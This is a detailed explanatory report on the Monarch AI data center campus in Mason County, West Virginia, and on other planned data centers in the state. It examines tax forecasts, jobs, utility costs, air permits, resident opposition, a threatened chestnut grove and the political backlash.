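| June (Nscale's web page) | More than $80 million | $40 million | "Hundreds" |
| August (Ernst & Young) | $105 million | $87 million | Nearly 700 |

Shapiro gave Hamilton the April figures and put the planned investment at $40 billion. The amount for schools more than doubled between Nscale's June web page and the August study, while the total rose by less than a third. Nscale's announcement does not explain either change or the methods behind the new figures.

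All of the $105 million would go to local recipients, so Monarch's full tax bill would have to be larger, about $175 million if 60% of it stays in Mason County. The state's formula would then send about $68 million to the schools and $37 million to county government. The total matches Ernst & Young's, but the schools' share is $19 million lower than in its estimate.

The difference probably comes from the host county's 30%. Muchow gives all of it to the county commission. If the schools and the commission instead split it in proportion to their regular levies, the schools would get about $86 million and the commission $19 million, almost exactly what Ernst & Young forecast. Allen and colleagues noted that the word "county" in the law is ambiguous, but they also read it as the commission. On that reading, Nscale has overstated what the schools would receive and understated what the commission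 would.

The Treasury's estimate of $90 million for schools is consistent with Nscale's forecast. If Monarch provided $68 million, Tamarack would provide the other $22 million, which is plausible for a project with an estimated cost of $12 billion (Schulz, 2026, *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*). But this is only weak support for the forecast, because the Treasury may have used Nscale's own figures.

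How the state values the property is a larger uncertainty. If it valued the first phase's chips at 5% of cost and everything else at full cost, as Muchow assumed for other projects, the tax bill would be about $380 million a year, more than twice the $175 million forecast. Ernst & Young may have assumed that the 5% rule would also cover much of the power and cooling equipment. The forecast could be too low even if Nscale builds only the first phase.

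Nobody will be able to check these figures soon. Matt Irby, the state tax commissioner, told lawmakers in May that it would be years before the state had a large data center to assess, Schulz reported.

### How many jobs?

The forecast of 700 permanent jobs is reasonable for a campus of this size, although most of the comparisons are also forecasts. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, estimated about 200 permanent jobs at a 400-megawatt campus in Kentucky, which would be 690 at Monarch's scale. The New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) expects 750 at the Jupiter data center project.

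Actual employment can be lower. Microsoft (2026) says each of its data center buildings in Licking County, Ohio, will employ about 50 people, which would suggest only about 150 for three buildings. But Monarch's buildings would be exceptionally large, and its engines will need many mechanics. The cluster of data centers in Quincy, Washington, provides about 900 direct jobs, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025).

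Shapiro also told Hamilton that Monarch could create six times as many jobs in the surrounding area, which is much harder to believe. New Mexico's model predicts 895 additional jobs from Jupiter, or about 1.2 for each direct one. At that ratio, Monarch would lead to about 840 additional jobs, not the 4,200 that Shapiro's claim implies.

The construction forecast is more plausible, since NetChoice's smaller Kentucky campus would need 2,800 to 3,400 workers a year. But "more than 6,000 jobs" may not mean 6,000 people on site at once. Economic studies often include jobs at suppliers and local businesses, and some count a person who works for two years as two jobs.

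Seven hundred jobs would matter in a county this small. Delegate Jim Butler told Hamilton that many would pay more than $100,000. If the average were $100,000, the payroll would be $70 million a year, less than the local tax revenue Nscale forecasts. Some of the workers will probably live across the river in Ohio and pay their state income tax there.

The first phase would cost $71 billion, or about $100 million per permanent job, and most of the money would go to chips made elsewhere. MATR's *What Would A Montana Data Center Cost?* (2026) reports a University of Montana study which estimated that only about 10% of a data center's cost would go to jobs and goods in Montana. The study also estimated local property tax of $33 million on a $20 billion project, or $1.65 million per billion dollars invested. Nscale's forecast of $105 million looks reasonable by comparison, at about $1.5 million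 per billion, although the two states' tax laws differ.

The state would also give up revenue to get those jobs. It waives its 6% sales tax on computers and building materials used directly in a high-technology business, Schulz reported. The $2.8 billion waived on Monarch's chips comes to $4 million per permanent job. Legislative auditors in Washington State found that a similar exemption for urban data centers cost about $800,000 per permanent job and attracted no new data centers, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). West Virginia's exemption is easier to defend, because without it Nscale could have put the chips in another state with a tax break.

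### What if only part of it opens?

Kelly Allen, who runs the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, told WKMS that forecasts for such projects usually assume the largest possible build-out, which may take decades or never happen. Allen compared the chance of a project going ahead at all to a coin flip.

The objection is fair when applied to the forecasts for the full 8 GW campus, including Butler's hope for a couple of thousand permanent jobs. It applies less to Ernst & Young's 700 jobs, which cover only the first phase, though that phase is uncertain too. If Nscale opened only Anthropic's building, scaling the forecast down to a third would give about $35 million in local tax and 230 jobs. The true figures might be somewhat higher, because one building would still need a gas connection, roads and security.

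### Electricity and gas bills

Monarch's effect on electricity bills should be small, since the 2025 law shields other customers from the campus's costs and the campus will not help pay for the grid. But the law does not control market prices. If data centers push up the price of gas, power from the grid's gas plants will cost more too. Nscale therefore went too far when it promised "no impact" on rates on a June web page and said state law guaranteed it.

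The campus would support the grid indirectly, through the 5% of the tax increment that goes to the grid fund. On a $175 million tax bill, that would be about $5 million a year, or roughly $5 for each electricity customer in the state. Tamarack is a much bigger risk to those customers because it plans to use the grid.

Gas customers have more reason to worry. A household with gas heat uses roughly 70 million Btu a year, so a price increase of 10 cents per million Btu would add $7 to its annual bill. If regional prices rose enough to close their October 2026 gap with the national benchmark, the household would pay about $160 more a year, but it would take many projects like Monarch to raise prices that much.

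Higher prices would benefit gas producers and the landowners who receive royalties. The state taxes gas production at 5%. At the mid-October price, the tax on the first phase's gas would raise about $7 million a year, though most of that would be new revenue only if drillers produced more gas to supply Monarch.

Hope Gas's $250 million pipeline is a separate risk. Utilities recover a pipeline's cost over decades, along with interest, taxes and a profit. If that came to 12% of the investment a year, it would be $30 million, or about $215 for each of Hope Gas's 140,000 customers. Nscale should pay most or all of this while Monarch is running, since certified projects must pay for the utility services they use. If the campus closed early, Hope Gas could ask the PSC to let it charge its other customers for the remaining cost. A long contract requiring Nscale to pay even if it takes no gas would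 reduce that risk, but only if Nscale can afford the payments.

### Roads, water and emergency services

The state would pay for most of the road wear, because it maintains nearly all public roads outside West Virginia's cities. The county would have to handle more ambulance calls, traffic accidents and demand for housing while thousands of construction workers are in the area.

Those costs come years before most of the tax revenue. The Board of Public Works has to value the property before anyone can tax it, so a building that opens in late 2027 will probably not produce much revenue before 2029. In the meantime, Nscale has given more than $1 million to local institutions and nonprofits, including $150,000 to the ambulance service and $250,000 to the sheriff's department. The service fees that the legislature authorized in 2026 could be a more dependable source of money.

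Existing water customers could end up repaying long-term debt if the county doubles the capacity of its Lakin treatment plant and the expected growth does not come. Nscale's water charges might not cover an expansion built for new residents and other businesses. The county could apply to the state's infrastructure grant fund, which would receive about $5 million a year from Monarch's taxes, but communities in the rest of the state could apply too.

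### If the tenant leaves or the chips lose value

Tax revenue would not fall as the chips age, because the state values them at 5% of their original cost regardless of age. If Nscale removed the chips from Anthropic's building without replacing them, the total tax would fall by about $11 million a year.

Losing the tenant could cost more, because Muchow expects the state to value data centers at least partly by the income they produce, and an empty building could be worth much less for tax purposes than a full one. Nscale would still owe tax on it, but a company without tenants might pay late or contest the valuation.

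The schools would be the most exposed. Even $68 million a year is more than the $54.9 million in property tax that Putnam County's schools budgeted for fiscal 2027, and Putnam has about twice as many people as Mason. If the school board used the money to hire teachers, it might have to lay them off when one company ran into trouble. New buildings, repairs and savings would be safer uses, at least until the campus has run steadily for several years.

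The state faces a similar problem with the income tax. Half of the increment, about $50 million a year from Monarch, would count toward the revenue targets that trigger permanent cuts in income-tax rates. The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025) estimates that two-thirds of the benefit would go to the richest fifth of households. The cuts would remain even if the data center closed, and the formula that pays for them expires at the end of 2055. Monarch's $50 million is about 1% of the state's general budget, so losing it would not cause a crisis, but the risk would grow if the state used revenue from many data centers to replace the income tax.

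## How have people in Mason and Putnam counties responded?

Much of the opposition comes from people who live beside the Monarch site or on the route of its gas pipeline. Supporters point to the jobs and the money for schools. By August 2026, 60% of homeowners in one neighborhood next to the campus had agreed to sell to the developers. A November school levy vote and national polling are only indirect evidence of what the rest of the county thinks.

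### What residents were told, and when

People in Mason County have known since August 2023 that a large project was coming, but the plans kept changing. Two years later, they included a plant that would make hydrogen from as much as 2,900 tons of coal a day, according to the West Virginia Chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation's *Newsletter* (2025). The plans changed to a gas-powered AI campus in January 2026, only three months before crews began preparing the land.

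About 60 people attended a meeting in Point Pleasant on March 17, the day Nscale announced that it was buying the campus. In early April, members of the House of Delegates organized a meeting for community and political leaders, who heard that the data center would not affect local utilities, Ross reported. That claim is fair for electricity, since the campus would be off the grid, but less certain for water, because the county may expand its treatment plant to keep up with growth.

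Even people who followed the project closely had trouble keeping up with it. In April, the West Virginia Chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation's *Newsletter* (2026) reported to members that Nvidia owned the property. Nvidia has invested in Nscale, but it had not bought the site.

The same newsletter described the group "We are Mason County", which opposes the loss of thousands of acres of farmland. Landowners also worried about noise, health, water use and demand for power. The concerns about noise and health are better founded than those about water and power, given that the engines emit formaldehyde and the cooling system should need little water.

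Kevin Queen, who lives up the road from the site, has tried to organize resistance. He told WKMS that local people had no real say, and that politicians went along with the project because they believed revenue figures from the companies. His complaint about the figures has some merit, because Nscale paid for the main economic study. County officials could not have used zoning to stop the campus once the 2025 law was in force, but they could have objected publicly or bargained harder.

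Opponents can still comment on the air permit. In May, Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group told Ross that the project was "not a done deal" and that enough public pressure could change it for the better. Changes seem more likely than a refusal, since the DEP approved the wood-burning plant on the same campus despite heavy opposition.

### Living beside the construction

Randy and Marsha Frame, who live next to the site, told WKMS in August that they had put up with daily construction noise for four months. Runoff flooded their yard in May. They also said that heavy machinery, including machines building a berm to prevent more floods, had shaken their house enough to damage its foundation.

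Flood damage is fairly easy to trace to a construction site when a trail of mud leads back to it. Vibration damage is harder to prove, because foundations also crack when soil settles or dries out. An engineer's record of the house's condition before the work began would help show the cause. Nscale could avoid many of these disputes by paying for independent inspections of nearby homes before each new stage of construction.

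The berm and other repairs may not have solved the flooding. In September, two months after the DEP ordered stronger controls, storms reportedly sent water and debris from the site onto neighboring properties again. Nscale said it would pay for the damage, according to Bot Mutiny.

The company has also been trying to buy nearby homes. By August, before the first data center building had gone up, 60% of the owners had agreed to sell. Some may have agreed because they liked the price and others because they expected the noise to get worse, so the figure doesn't show how many support the campus.

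Nscale can afford to offer homeowners generous prices. If it bought 100 homes at $300,000 each, it would spend $30 million, about what Anthropic would pay for computing in a day and a half. Each purchase also leaves one fewer household to complain about noise or challenge a permit. The state sets no minimum distance from homes, so Nscale is in effect creating its own buffer, though owners who refuse to sell will still live inside it.

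The Frames want to stay. Marsha Frame called the project "the death of our dream", and Randy said watching the neighbors leave was like losing a family member every day. A high price for their house would not make up for that loss. Staying could also become a financial risk, because Nscale might be the only serious buyer if they later decided to sell.

### The case for the campus

Point Pleasant's mayor, Amber Tatterson, is hopeful but cautious. After the April meeting, she acknowledged the opposition and told Ross that local leaders hoped the finished campus would be "what we're being told".

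Nscale's Daniel Shapiro tried to reassure residents about noise. Shapiro said that the data centers they had heard about were 10 to 15 years old and that Monarch would have noise-reduction equipment similar to that in hospitals. Newer equipment can be quieter, but a hospital normally runs its generators only for tests and emergencies, while Monarch would run hundreds of engines day and night.

Nscale also handed out checks at the April meeting. Besides its gifts to the sheriff's department and the ambulance service, it gave $50,000 to the Mason County Economic Development Authority for technology to help recruit businesses. Shapiro said the company wanted to support the community "before we show up." It has also given $500,000 for education.

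The more than $1 million that Nscale has given locally is small for a project of this size, equal to a little over an hour of Anthropic's planned payments. The development authority's job is to attract companies like Nscale, and it has now taken money from one, so its support is weak evidence of what residents think.

Jobs are a more substantial benefit, and some already exist. The people who hold them benefit from Monarch even if its later phases never open. Nscale was still hiring workers for the site in September, according to Jenkins.

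The columnist T.J. Meadows made a broader case for data centers in December, a day after the school superintendent in Kanawha County, which includes Charleston, proposed closing six elementary schools. Meadows argued that tax revenue from data centers could help some counties keep their schools open, and that turning it down would be a "catastrophic mistake". Falling enrollment is part of the reason for the proposed closures. New revenue would not bring the students back, but it could pay to keep a small school open.

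Nicholas Preservati of the state Office of Energy responds to worries about asthma and other lung diseases by arguing that better jobs would improve people's health. West Virginia also has high rates of obesity, heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses. Higher incomes do tend to go with better health, but 700 permanent jobs would go to fewer than 3% of the county's residents, even if no one commuted from elsewhere. The people who breathed the most exhaust would not necessarily get the jobs. The state can also seek the jobs while insisting on strict pollution limits.

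### How opinion divides

The November renewal of Mason County's school excess levy is weak evidence of support for Monarch. The levy funds schools whether or not data centers are built, and an opponent of the project would have just as much reason as a supporter to want it taxed.

National polling suggests that opposition could be widespread. In July, Walayat (2026) reported in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* that 70% of Americans do not want a data center near them. Mason County residents have lived near large coal plants for decades, so another power plant may seem less alarming to them. But this project's 864 engines, which most data centers don't have, could make opposition stronger there than elsewhere.

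The people who attend meetings and post online are a poor sample of the county. Sixty people are about one in 400 residents. People who live beside the site have a strong reason to turn up. Those ten miles away who might get a job there, or whose children might get a better school, have much less reason to. Many of the campus's public supporters are officials or work for Nscale, so they aren't representative either.

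Some of these disputes depend little on how many people oppose the campus. Even if most of the county wanted it, the Frames would still have a claim to compensation for a damaged foundation. Majority opinion would be more relevant to whether Monarch should expand to 8 GW, because the expansion would affect many more people.

### A pipeline through an off-grid farm

Some of the people most affected by Monarch live in another county. Jordan Charbonneau and Scott Lanham farm land in Putnam County that belongs to Lanham's family. They spent three years building a home there that uses no public utilities, and they shower with collected rainwater. The pipeline that would supply Monarch's gas is due to cross their land, according to *West Virginia groups and local governments demand data center oversight* (Johnson, 2026).

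This is Hope Gas's Prosperity Line, which also passes through other people's backyards. Johnson reported that the state had approved it by late October. The approval came at least two months after Hope Gas had hoped to start work, so the line will probably not be ready before early 2027.

A pipeline company can usually pay for an easement, the right to bury the pipe and come back to maintain it, instead of buying a whole farm. The owner keeps the land but generally can't build or grow trees over the pipe. A typical permanent strip is about 50 feet wide, so 1,000 feet of pipeline takes up a little over an acre. Crews often need about twice that width during construction.

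If an owner refuses, the company may be able to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment. Walayat described power companies elsewhere using it to serve data centers. West Virginia allows takings for a gas pipeline only if the pipeline serves the public.

In 2016 the state's Supreme Court applied that condition to the Mountain Valley Pipeline. It upheld an order that kept the developers from surveying a Monroe County couple's land without permission, because the developers had not shown that the pipeline would serve the public in West Virginia. A federal certificate later gave the developers the power to take land, but the Prosperity Line would lie entirely within the state, so state law would presumably govern it.

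Hope Gas has a better case than those developers did, because it is a West Virginia utility and says it will extend service to homes and businesses. But the first phase of the line is mainly for one private campus, and the extensions would come later. A court might well accept that a utility's pipeline is for public use even if one customer takes most of the gas. Landowners would have a stronger argument if Hope Gas never built the extensions, but the first phase would already be built by then.

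Compensation is normally based on the land's market value, which works reasonably well for a field the owner can replace with a similar one. But a buyer might pay little extra for the systems Charbonneau and Lanham built to live without utilities, so it works less well for them. They also have little use for new gas service.

Putnam County as a whole would not gain much either. By a rough estimate, its share of Monarch's property tax would be about $300,000 a year, plus the tax on its part of the pipeline, while Nscale expects $105 million a year to stay in Mason County. Because Monarch would generate its power on site, the region would not need new power lines for it, but the pipeline carrying its fuel would still have to cross other people's land.

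In September the Putnam County Commission passed a resolution setting out what it expects of data center developers. Charbonneau called it "a good sign" but doubted that it would have any effect under the state's law.

### The chestnut grove

The dispute that has drawn national attention is over a little more than an acre of American chestnuts, an orchard of about 200 trees that still stands at the former Clements State Nursery, on the planned campus. *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* (Cole, 2026) reports that American chestnuts once numbered as many as four billion, until a fungal blight discovered in 1904 nearly wiped them out.

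Mark Double, a past president of the West Virginia Chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation, says all the remaining trees have the blight, though most have survived for 35 years. They are valuable mainly for their nuts. Volunteers collected 1,000 nuts around the state in 2024, and all but 50 came from Clements, according to the chapter. The chapter grows the nuts into seedlings and gives them to its members and to government agencies. Breeders can also cross surviving American trees with blight-resistant hybrids, which helps preserve the local trees' genes.

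The West Virginia Chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation has been asking about the grove's future since at least 2024. James Bailey, then the state's commerce secretary, replied that the trees would stay, that Fidelis would look after them, and that the state still owned and controlled the land, according to the chapter's *Newsletter* (2024). But a spokesperson for Governor Morrisey said this October that the state had signed a binding purchase option in 2023. Such an option gives its holder the right to buy on agreed terms, so the state still owned the land when Bailey wrote but could no longer refuse a sale.

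Officials gave less information in response to later inquiries. In July 2025 the director of the state Division of Forestry had no details about the orchard's future. In April 2026 the West Virginia Chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation said that neither the commerce secretary's office nor the governor's had responded to its questions about the data center. One member, David King, wrote to Mason County Commission president Rick Handley to suggest that the developers work with the foundation to preserve the orchard.

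Then a rumor spread online that bulldozers were ready to destroy the grove after November 1, 2026. Goldberry Grove, a local orchard that had posted the claim, declined to give 404 Media an on-the-record source for it. Nscale said it had never planned to cut down the trees and had always meant to make them part of the campus. According to Bot Mutiny, Nscale had an agreement to buy the nursery but did not yet own it.

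There was also confusion about the developer. The American Chestnut Foundation's *West Virginia News* passed on Project Tamarack's assurance that its data center would not affect the grove. This was true but irrelevant, as commenters noted, because the grove is on the Monarch site.

On October 10, Morrisey announced that Nscale would pay to preserve and move the trees (Jenkins, 2026, *Morrisey issues statement about tree preservation in Mason County*). The plan is to move them elsewhere on the property, possibly to an arboretum, in late 2027, when they are dormant. The online campaign probably helped bring this about, even though no public evidence supported its most alarming claim. The chapter's more careful letters had not produced a public plan in two years.

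Amy Metheny, a forest pathologist on the chapter's board, says moving the trees would kill them within two to five years. The governor's office answers that the trees are likely to keep dying where they are. It cites the state Department of Agriculture, which thinks moving them with proper care might improve their health, though some would die.

Metheny's warning is more convincing. Chestnut blight kills the trunk and branches but usually doesn't kill the roots, which can send up new shoots for decades. Moving a mature tree cuts off many of the roots that have kept these trees alive. The Department of Agriculture may be right that the grove is declining, but a slow decline would leave time for many more harvests.

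The state could reduce the loss by making sure volunteers can gather the 2027 nuts, which should ripen before the move. A harvest like the one in 2024 would provide about 950 nuts. But new trees would not replace the orchard quickly. One grower in Tyler County waited 20 years for chestnuts planted around 2003 to produce seed. Perhaps a thousand other wild trees survive near Keyser, but they are on private land and most are still saplings.

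The trees may not have to move. The grove takes up about 0.05% of the planned campus. A nearby resident who had spoken with state agencies told The American Chestnut Foundation that the land is for Monarch's second phase. That phase had no start date when Shapiro discussed it in April. If the resident is right, Nscale could leave the trees where they are in 2027 without delaying Anthropic's building, and later design the second phase around them.

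## How have other projects in the state fared, and could local control return?

None of the other large data centers planned in West Virginia appears to have opened by early December 2026. Ridgeline and Adams Fork, the projects most like Monarch, have had air permits for more than a year but have no announced customers. In November, Democrats who had campaigned for local control more than doubled their seats in the legislature. Republicans still have enough votes to keep the 2025 law as it is, though some also want residents to have more say.

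| Project | Size | Power source | State certification | Air permit | Announced customer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeline (Tucker County) | 1.66 GW gas plant, possibly 5 GW in all | On-site gas turbines, with solar proposed | None; had not applied by August | August 2025 | None | "Conceptual", according to the developer; permit under challenge |
| Adams Fork (two sites, Mingo County) | 2.4 GW at each site | On-site gas engines | None known | October 2025, both sites | None | Planned; residents have sued |
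| Google at Buffalo (Putnam County) | Unclear | Unclear | None known | None known | Google | Announced |
| Penzance (Berkeley County) | At least 90 MW, the legal minimum | Unclear | High-impact data center | None known | None known | Announced, at about $4 billion |
| Tamarack (Mason County) | 2.16 GW of demand | Public grid | High-impact data center | None known | None known | Announced, at $12 billion |

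Monarch has a signed customer and crews at work, but it still lacks the air permit that Ridgeline and Adams Fork already have.

### How Tucker County found out about Ridgeline

In March 2025 a local environmentalist noticed a vague legal notice in a newspaper, according to Brookings' *Will a data center be good for Thomas and Davis* (2025). The company Fundamental Data wanted an air permit for a large power plant between Thomas and Davis. Alan Tomson, the mayor of Davis, called the mayor of Thomas, the president of the county commission and the head of the local development authority, but none of them had heard of it. More than 400 people joined a town hall meeting in early April, and opponents formed the group Tucker United the next day.

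The plant would have gas turbines with steam generators, and 30 million gallons of diesel as backup fuel. Marcellus Drilling News' *Antis Challenge Gas-Fired Data Center Approval in Tucker County, WV* listed its capacity as 1,656 MW and said the whole complex could eventually cover 10,000 acres. Tomson said the site was less than a mile from houses in Davis and a school in Thomas.

Ridgeline threatens local businesses more directly than Monarch does, because Thomas and Davis have replaced coal and timber with art, music and outdoor recreation. About a million tourists visit the area each year. Some longtime residents would still welcome other kinds of work. Dan Parks, who runs a local news site, told Brookings that these residents feel newcomers have little sympathy for people who don't want to wait tables or work at a ski hill.

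Fundamental Data blacked out much of its application, claiming trade secrets. The DEP questioned these claims on April 25 and paused its review, but accepted them on May 12, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Groups appeal Air Quality Board ruling over Ridgeline power plant permit* (2025).

The agency then received 1,605 written comments and 18 spoken ones, most of them against the permit. Many came from an online program or repeated each other, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Final Determination*, so there were fewer than 1,605 independent opinions. The DEP refused to extend the 30-day comment period because the project had already received so much publicity. That was a reasonable answer to people who wanted more time, but the publicity did not give them the missing information.

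In response to comments from the public and the EPA, the DEP added limits on formaldehyde and required hourly instead of daily records of fuel use. Opponents of Monarch could win similar changes even if they cannot stop its permit.

### Can such a large plant be a minor source?

The DEP approved Ridgeline in August 2025 as a synthetic minor source, a plant that avoids the stricter review for major sources by accepting limits on its pollution. This saved the developer time, as the DEP decided in less than five months, while Monarch, a major source, had waited more than seven months by early December.

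Tucker United, the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy and the Sierra Club argue that the DEP misclassified the plant and underestimated its emissions, according to the Conservancy's *Air Quality Permit fight continues against proposed Ridgeline power plant* (2026). The plant's size, which the groups often cite, does not settle its legal classification, because federal rules take enforceable limits into account when they define what a plant could emit. A very large plant can be a minor source if its controls are good enough or it runs for few enough hours, and Ridgeline's permit limits both its emissions and its hours. The groups' stronger argument is that the plant may not be able to stay within those limits.

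Fundamental Data based its estimate of Ridgeline's formaldehyde emissions on figures from the turbine manufacturer. The DEP acknowledged that the EPA's standard emission factors could have made Ridgeline a major source. By a rough calculation, those factors give about 30 tons a year for a 1,656 MW plant running constantly, three times the major-source threshold.

The manufacturer's figures may well be more accurate for this turbine, but nobody can check them at Ridgeline until the plant is running. The DEP therefore required a formaldehyde test after startup. If the plant failed, the state would have to make its owner add equipment, run the plant less or go through the review the project had avoided. Regulators would find that much harder with a finished plant than asking for a different design now.

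The opponents appealed to the state Air Quality Board, which held a two-day hearing in December 2025. Schulz reports in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County* that the board rejected all but one of their objections on February 5, 2026. Fundamental Data said the ruling affirmed that its plans were consistent with state law. The opponents complained that the board had addressed only 15 of their 17 objections.

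However, the board said the plant's potential to emit "greatly exceeds the limits contained in the permit" and ordered additional tests of the exhaust stacks once the plant is operating. It presumably meant what the turbines could release without those limits. If so, the board accepted the classification but doubted that the plant would comply with the limits. The extra tests are useful, but each one shows only what the plant releases that day.

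The other main dispute is over secrecy. Air pollution law generally protects trade secrets but does not let companies hide emissions data. Some information may be both, because details of the equipment may reveal how a company calculated its emissions. The opponents have the better argument here, because Ridgeline is a minor source only if it can stay within its permit limits. The permit publishes those limits, as the state can point out, but the public needs the figures behind them to judge whether Ridgeline can comply.

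### Why no court has ruled on the permit

On March 6, 2026, the three groups appealed the board's decision to both the Intermediate Court of Appeals and the state Supreme Court, because state law seemed to give conflicting directions about where to appeal. The Supreme Court did not accept the filing. At the Intermediate Court, two of the three judges asked to withdraw from the case after environmental groups raised concerns about conflicts of interest, Legal Newsline reported.

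The groups argued that the Intermediate Court could hear the case, while Fundamental Data and the DEP said it belonged in the Supreme Court. The air permit statute supports the company and the agency. West Virginia Code's *Judicial review of Air Quality Board orders* sends permit disputes to the Supreme Court within 30 days, unless everyone agrees to use the Kanawha County circuit court.

On August 26 the Intermediate Court dismissed the appeal for that reason. It also dismissed an earlier case about the redactions in the draft permit as moot, because the DEP had since issued the final permit. The court said the groups could still raise the secrecy issue in an appeal of the final permit. Coyne (2026) reported in *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups’ challenges to Fundamental Data permit* that the court could not transfer the case itself, but said it "would find good cause"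 to accept a late filing, since the delay was not the parties' fault.

At the end of August, the groups planned to ask the Supreme Court which court should hear their case. There appeared to be no ruling by early December, almost sixteen months after the DEP approved the permit. Olivia Miller of the Highlands Conservancy said the groups were disappointed that "no court has heard the merits".

The permit has stayed valid throughout, which suggests that an appeal alone would not necessarily stop Nscale from installing its engines at Monarch. Opponents could not use the minor-source argument against Monarch, but they could still challenge the pollution controls or the computer modeling.

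Fundamental Data has other work to do before it can build. At the end of July, the DEP asked it to show that it controlled the site, and the company provided a purchase and sale agreement (Schulz, 2026, *Proposed Tucker County Data Center Developer Provides Proof Of Property Ownership*). Such an agreement normally gives a company the right to buy land but does not show that the company owns it.

The company also had not applied for state certification by late August. Coyne reported that companies intending to build a microgrid or a high-impact data center have 10 days to apply. Fundamental Data says the requirement does not cover Ridgeline yet because the project is still "conceptual". But the company has sought a permit to build a particular power plant and defended that permit in court, which is hard to reconcile with its claim.

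### Adams Fork

TransGas Development Systems, a New York company, plans two off-grid power plants in Mingo County, in the southern coalfields. One would be on a former golf course at Wharncliffe and the other at an industrial park near the Logan County line. Each would have 117 engines and produce more than 2,400 MW, according to Howes's *Despite public pushback, West Virginia approves air quality permits*. TransGas applied in April 2025, and the DEP issued both permits on October 2.

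Each engine at Wharncliffe would produce 28,194 horsepower, about eight times as much as one of Monarch's. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Construction Permit R13-3715* (2025) also lists 40 diesel tanks there that would hold 6.8 million gallons in total. If the engines can burn diesel, as the tanks suggest, a full supply would run the plant at full power for about two days. The fuel in Ridgeline's planned tanks could last about two weeks. Monarch has no comparable backup for its gas engines, but its neighbors would face less risk from a large fuel spill or from diesel's dirtier exhaust.

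TransGas does not appear to have announced a data center customer. It has linked the power plants to a proposed ammonia factory that would be the largest in the world, and it forecasts 5,000 construction jobs and 300 permanent ones. Critics told Howes that the company had announced major projects in Mingo County three times in 17 years and completed none of them. Howes works for the Highlands Conservancy, which opposes such projects, but that record, if accurate, is a good reason to doubt the company's plans.

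An air permit is therefore weak evidence that a company will build. Applying for one costs very little compared with building a power plant, and it can help a developer look for customers and lenders. A signed contract like Nscale's with Anthropic gives investors stronger evidence.

Some Wharncliffe residents have sued the developers and federal regulators to block the project. The case was still pending when Mountain State Spotlight reported on it before the November election. Residents worry about noise and about their water supply, which already fails often. TransGas plans to take its water from an old mine. The governor's office said at the time of the report that the state had not certified the project and that it was too early to assume what any development would look like.

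### Why Tamarack's use of the grid matters

Starwood's Tamarack campus in West Columbia has state certification as a high-impact data center but will have no power plant of its own, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026). Starwood evidently thinks West Virginia is worth choosing even without on-site power. Certification still gives the campus the tax rules and protection from local regulation.

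This weakens the argument that only private power plants can bring gigawatt-scale data centers to the state, but doesn't refute it, because Tamarack has no known customer and apparently no public date for its full power supply. Monarch's spare engines and dedicated pipeline will look like an expensive way to save time if the utility can deliver 2.16 GW within a few years, but Nscale's choice will look much better if it can't.

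Starwood's $12 billion estimate may cover only the buildings, or only the first stage of the project. It comes to about $5.6 million per megawatt of demand, compared with about $13 million at Monarch, excluding chips. Monarch's power plant accounts for only a small part of the difference.

If Tamarack used 2.16 GW all year, it would consume 18.9 million megawatt-hours, or 57% of what all the state's existing customers bought in 2024. It would also need more electricity than West Virginia now exports, and about nine times as much power as PJM had forecast for new very large customers in the state by 2035.

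The 2025 law's ban on passing costs to other customers does not cover projects like Tamarack. If Tamarack needed $1 billion of new lines and substations, and the utility recovered 12% of that a year, the annual charge would be $120 million. That is about $120 for each electricity customer in the state if Starwood paid none of it. The PSC could prevent this by requiring a long contract with minimum payments, and the Department of Commerce could enforce its August policy on grid costs. But the law itself protects customers best against projects like Monarch, which need little from the grid, and much less against projects that depend on it.

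### What counties can still do

Rick Handley, president of the Mason County Commission, does not oppose data centers and appreciates Nscale's donations and job training. But he said companies can build as many data centers as they want in a county "and we can't do anything" (Johnson, 2026, *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*). The governor's August plan promised to involve communities, but Johnson found that key parts of it had no force of law.

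Putnam County's September resolution, which followed Google's announcement of a data center in the town of Buffalo, asks developers to pay the full cost of their utilities, protect water and reduce light and noise, according to *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (Johnson, 2026).

A resolution like this states the commission's position, and a developer who ignores it would not normally face a fine. State law also prevents the county from turning it into a binding noise or lighting ordinance for a certified project, though the county might be able to do more if Google did not seek certification. The resolution could still help in negotiations, since Google has a public reputation to protect and may want the county's cooperation on roads and water.

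In June, the state Supreme Court ruled that the state's environmental regulations do not entirely override municipal zoning of gas drilling, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV Supreme Court Upholds Some Local Zoning for Gas Drilling* (2026). The ruling probably won't restore local control over data centers, because House Bill 2014 explicitly exempts certified data centers from local zoning.

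The legislature is the remaining route to restoring local control. During the 2026 session, Democrats proposed removing the ban on local ordinances and requiring developers to disclose their expected water use. A Republican-backed proposal would have let people living near a data center put it to a vote. The Republican majority blocked all of these proposals, Mountain State Spotlight reported.

A neighborhood vote would give the most weight to the people who would live with the noise and exhaust. It could also let a small group reject tax revenue that the rest of the county wanted. The result would depend heavily on who could vote, because people living beside the Monarch site might well vote differently from Mason County as a whole.

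### What the November elections changed

Democrats will hold 21 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates, up from nine, and four of the 34 in the Senate, up from two, according to unofficial results in The Intelligencer's *Blue Splash* (2026). Many of them campaigned on local control. John Williams defeated Republican incumbent Mike Oliverio in the Senate, and Jenny Thacker defeated Republican incumbent Bill Ridenour in a Jefferson County House race. Both campaigned against unregulated data center development, according to Johnson's *These elected West Virginia Democrats ran on data centers* (2026).

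Marcellus Drilling News' *West Virginia Stays Red, But Data Center Backlash Costs GOP Seats* (2026) attributed the gains to data centers, particularly House Bill 2014. The newsletter supports the gas industry, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlash. But Democrats also did well nationally, and Johnson's reporting also attributed the state results to anger over insurance and education. The backlash against data centers probably helped some candidates, though it is hard to say how many seats it decided. Comparing districts with and without proposed projects would provide better evidence than the statewide total.

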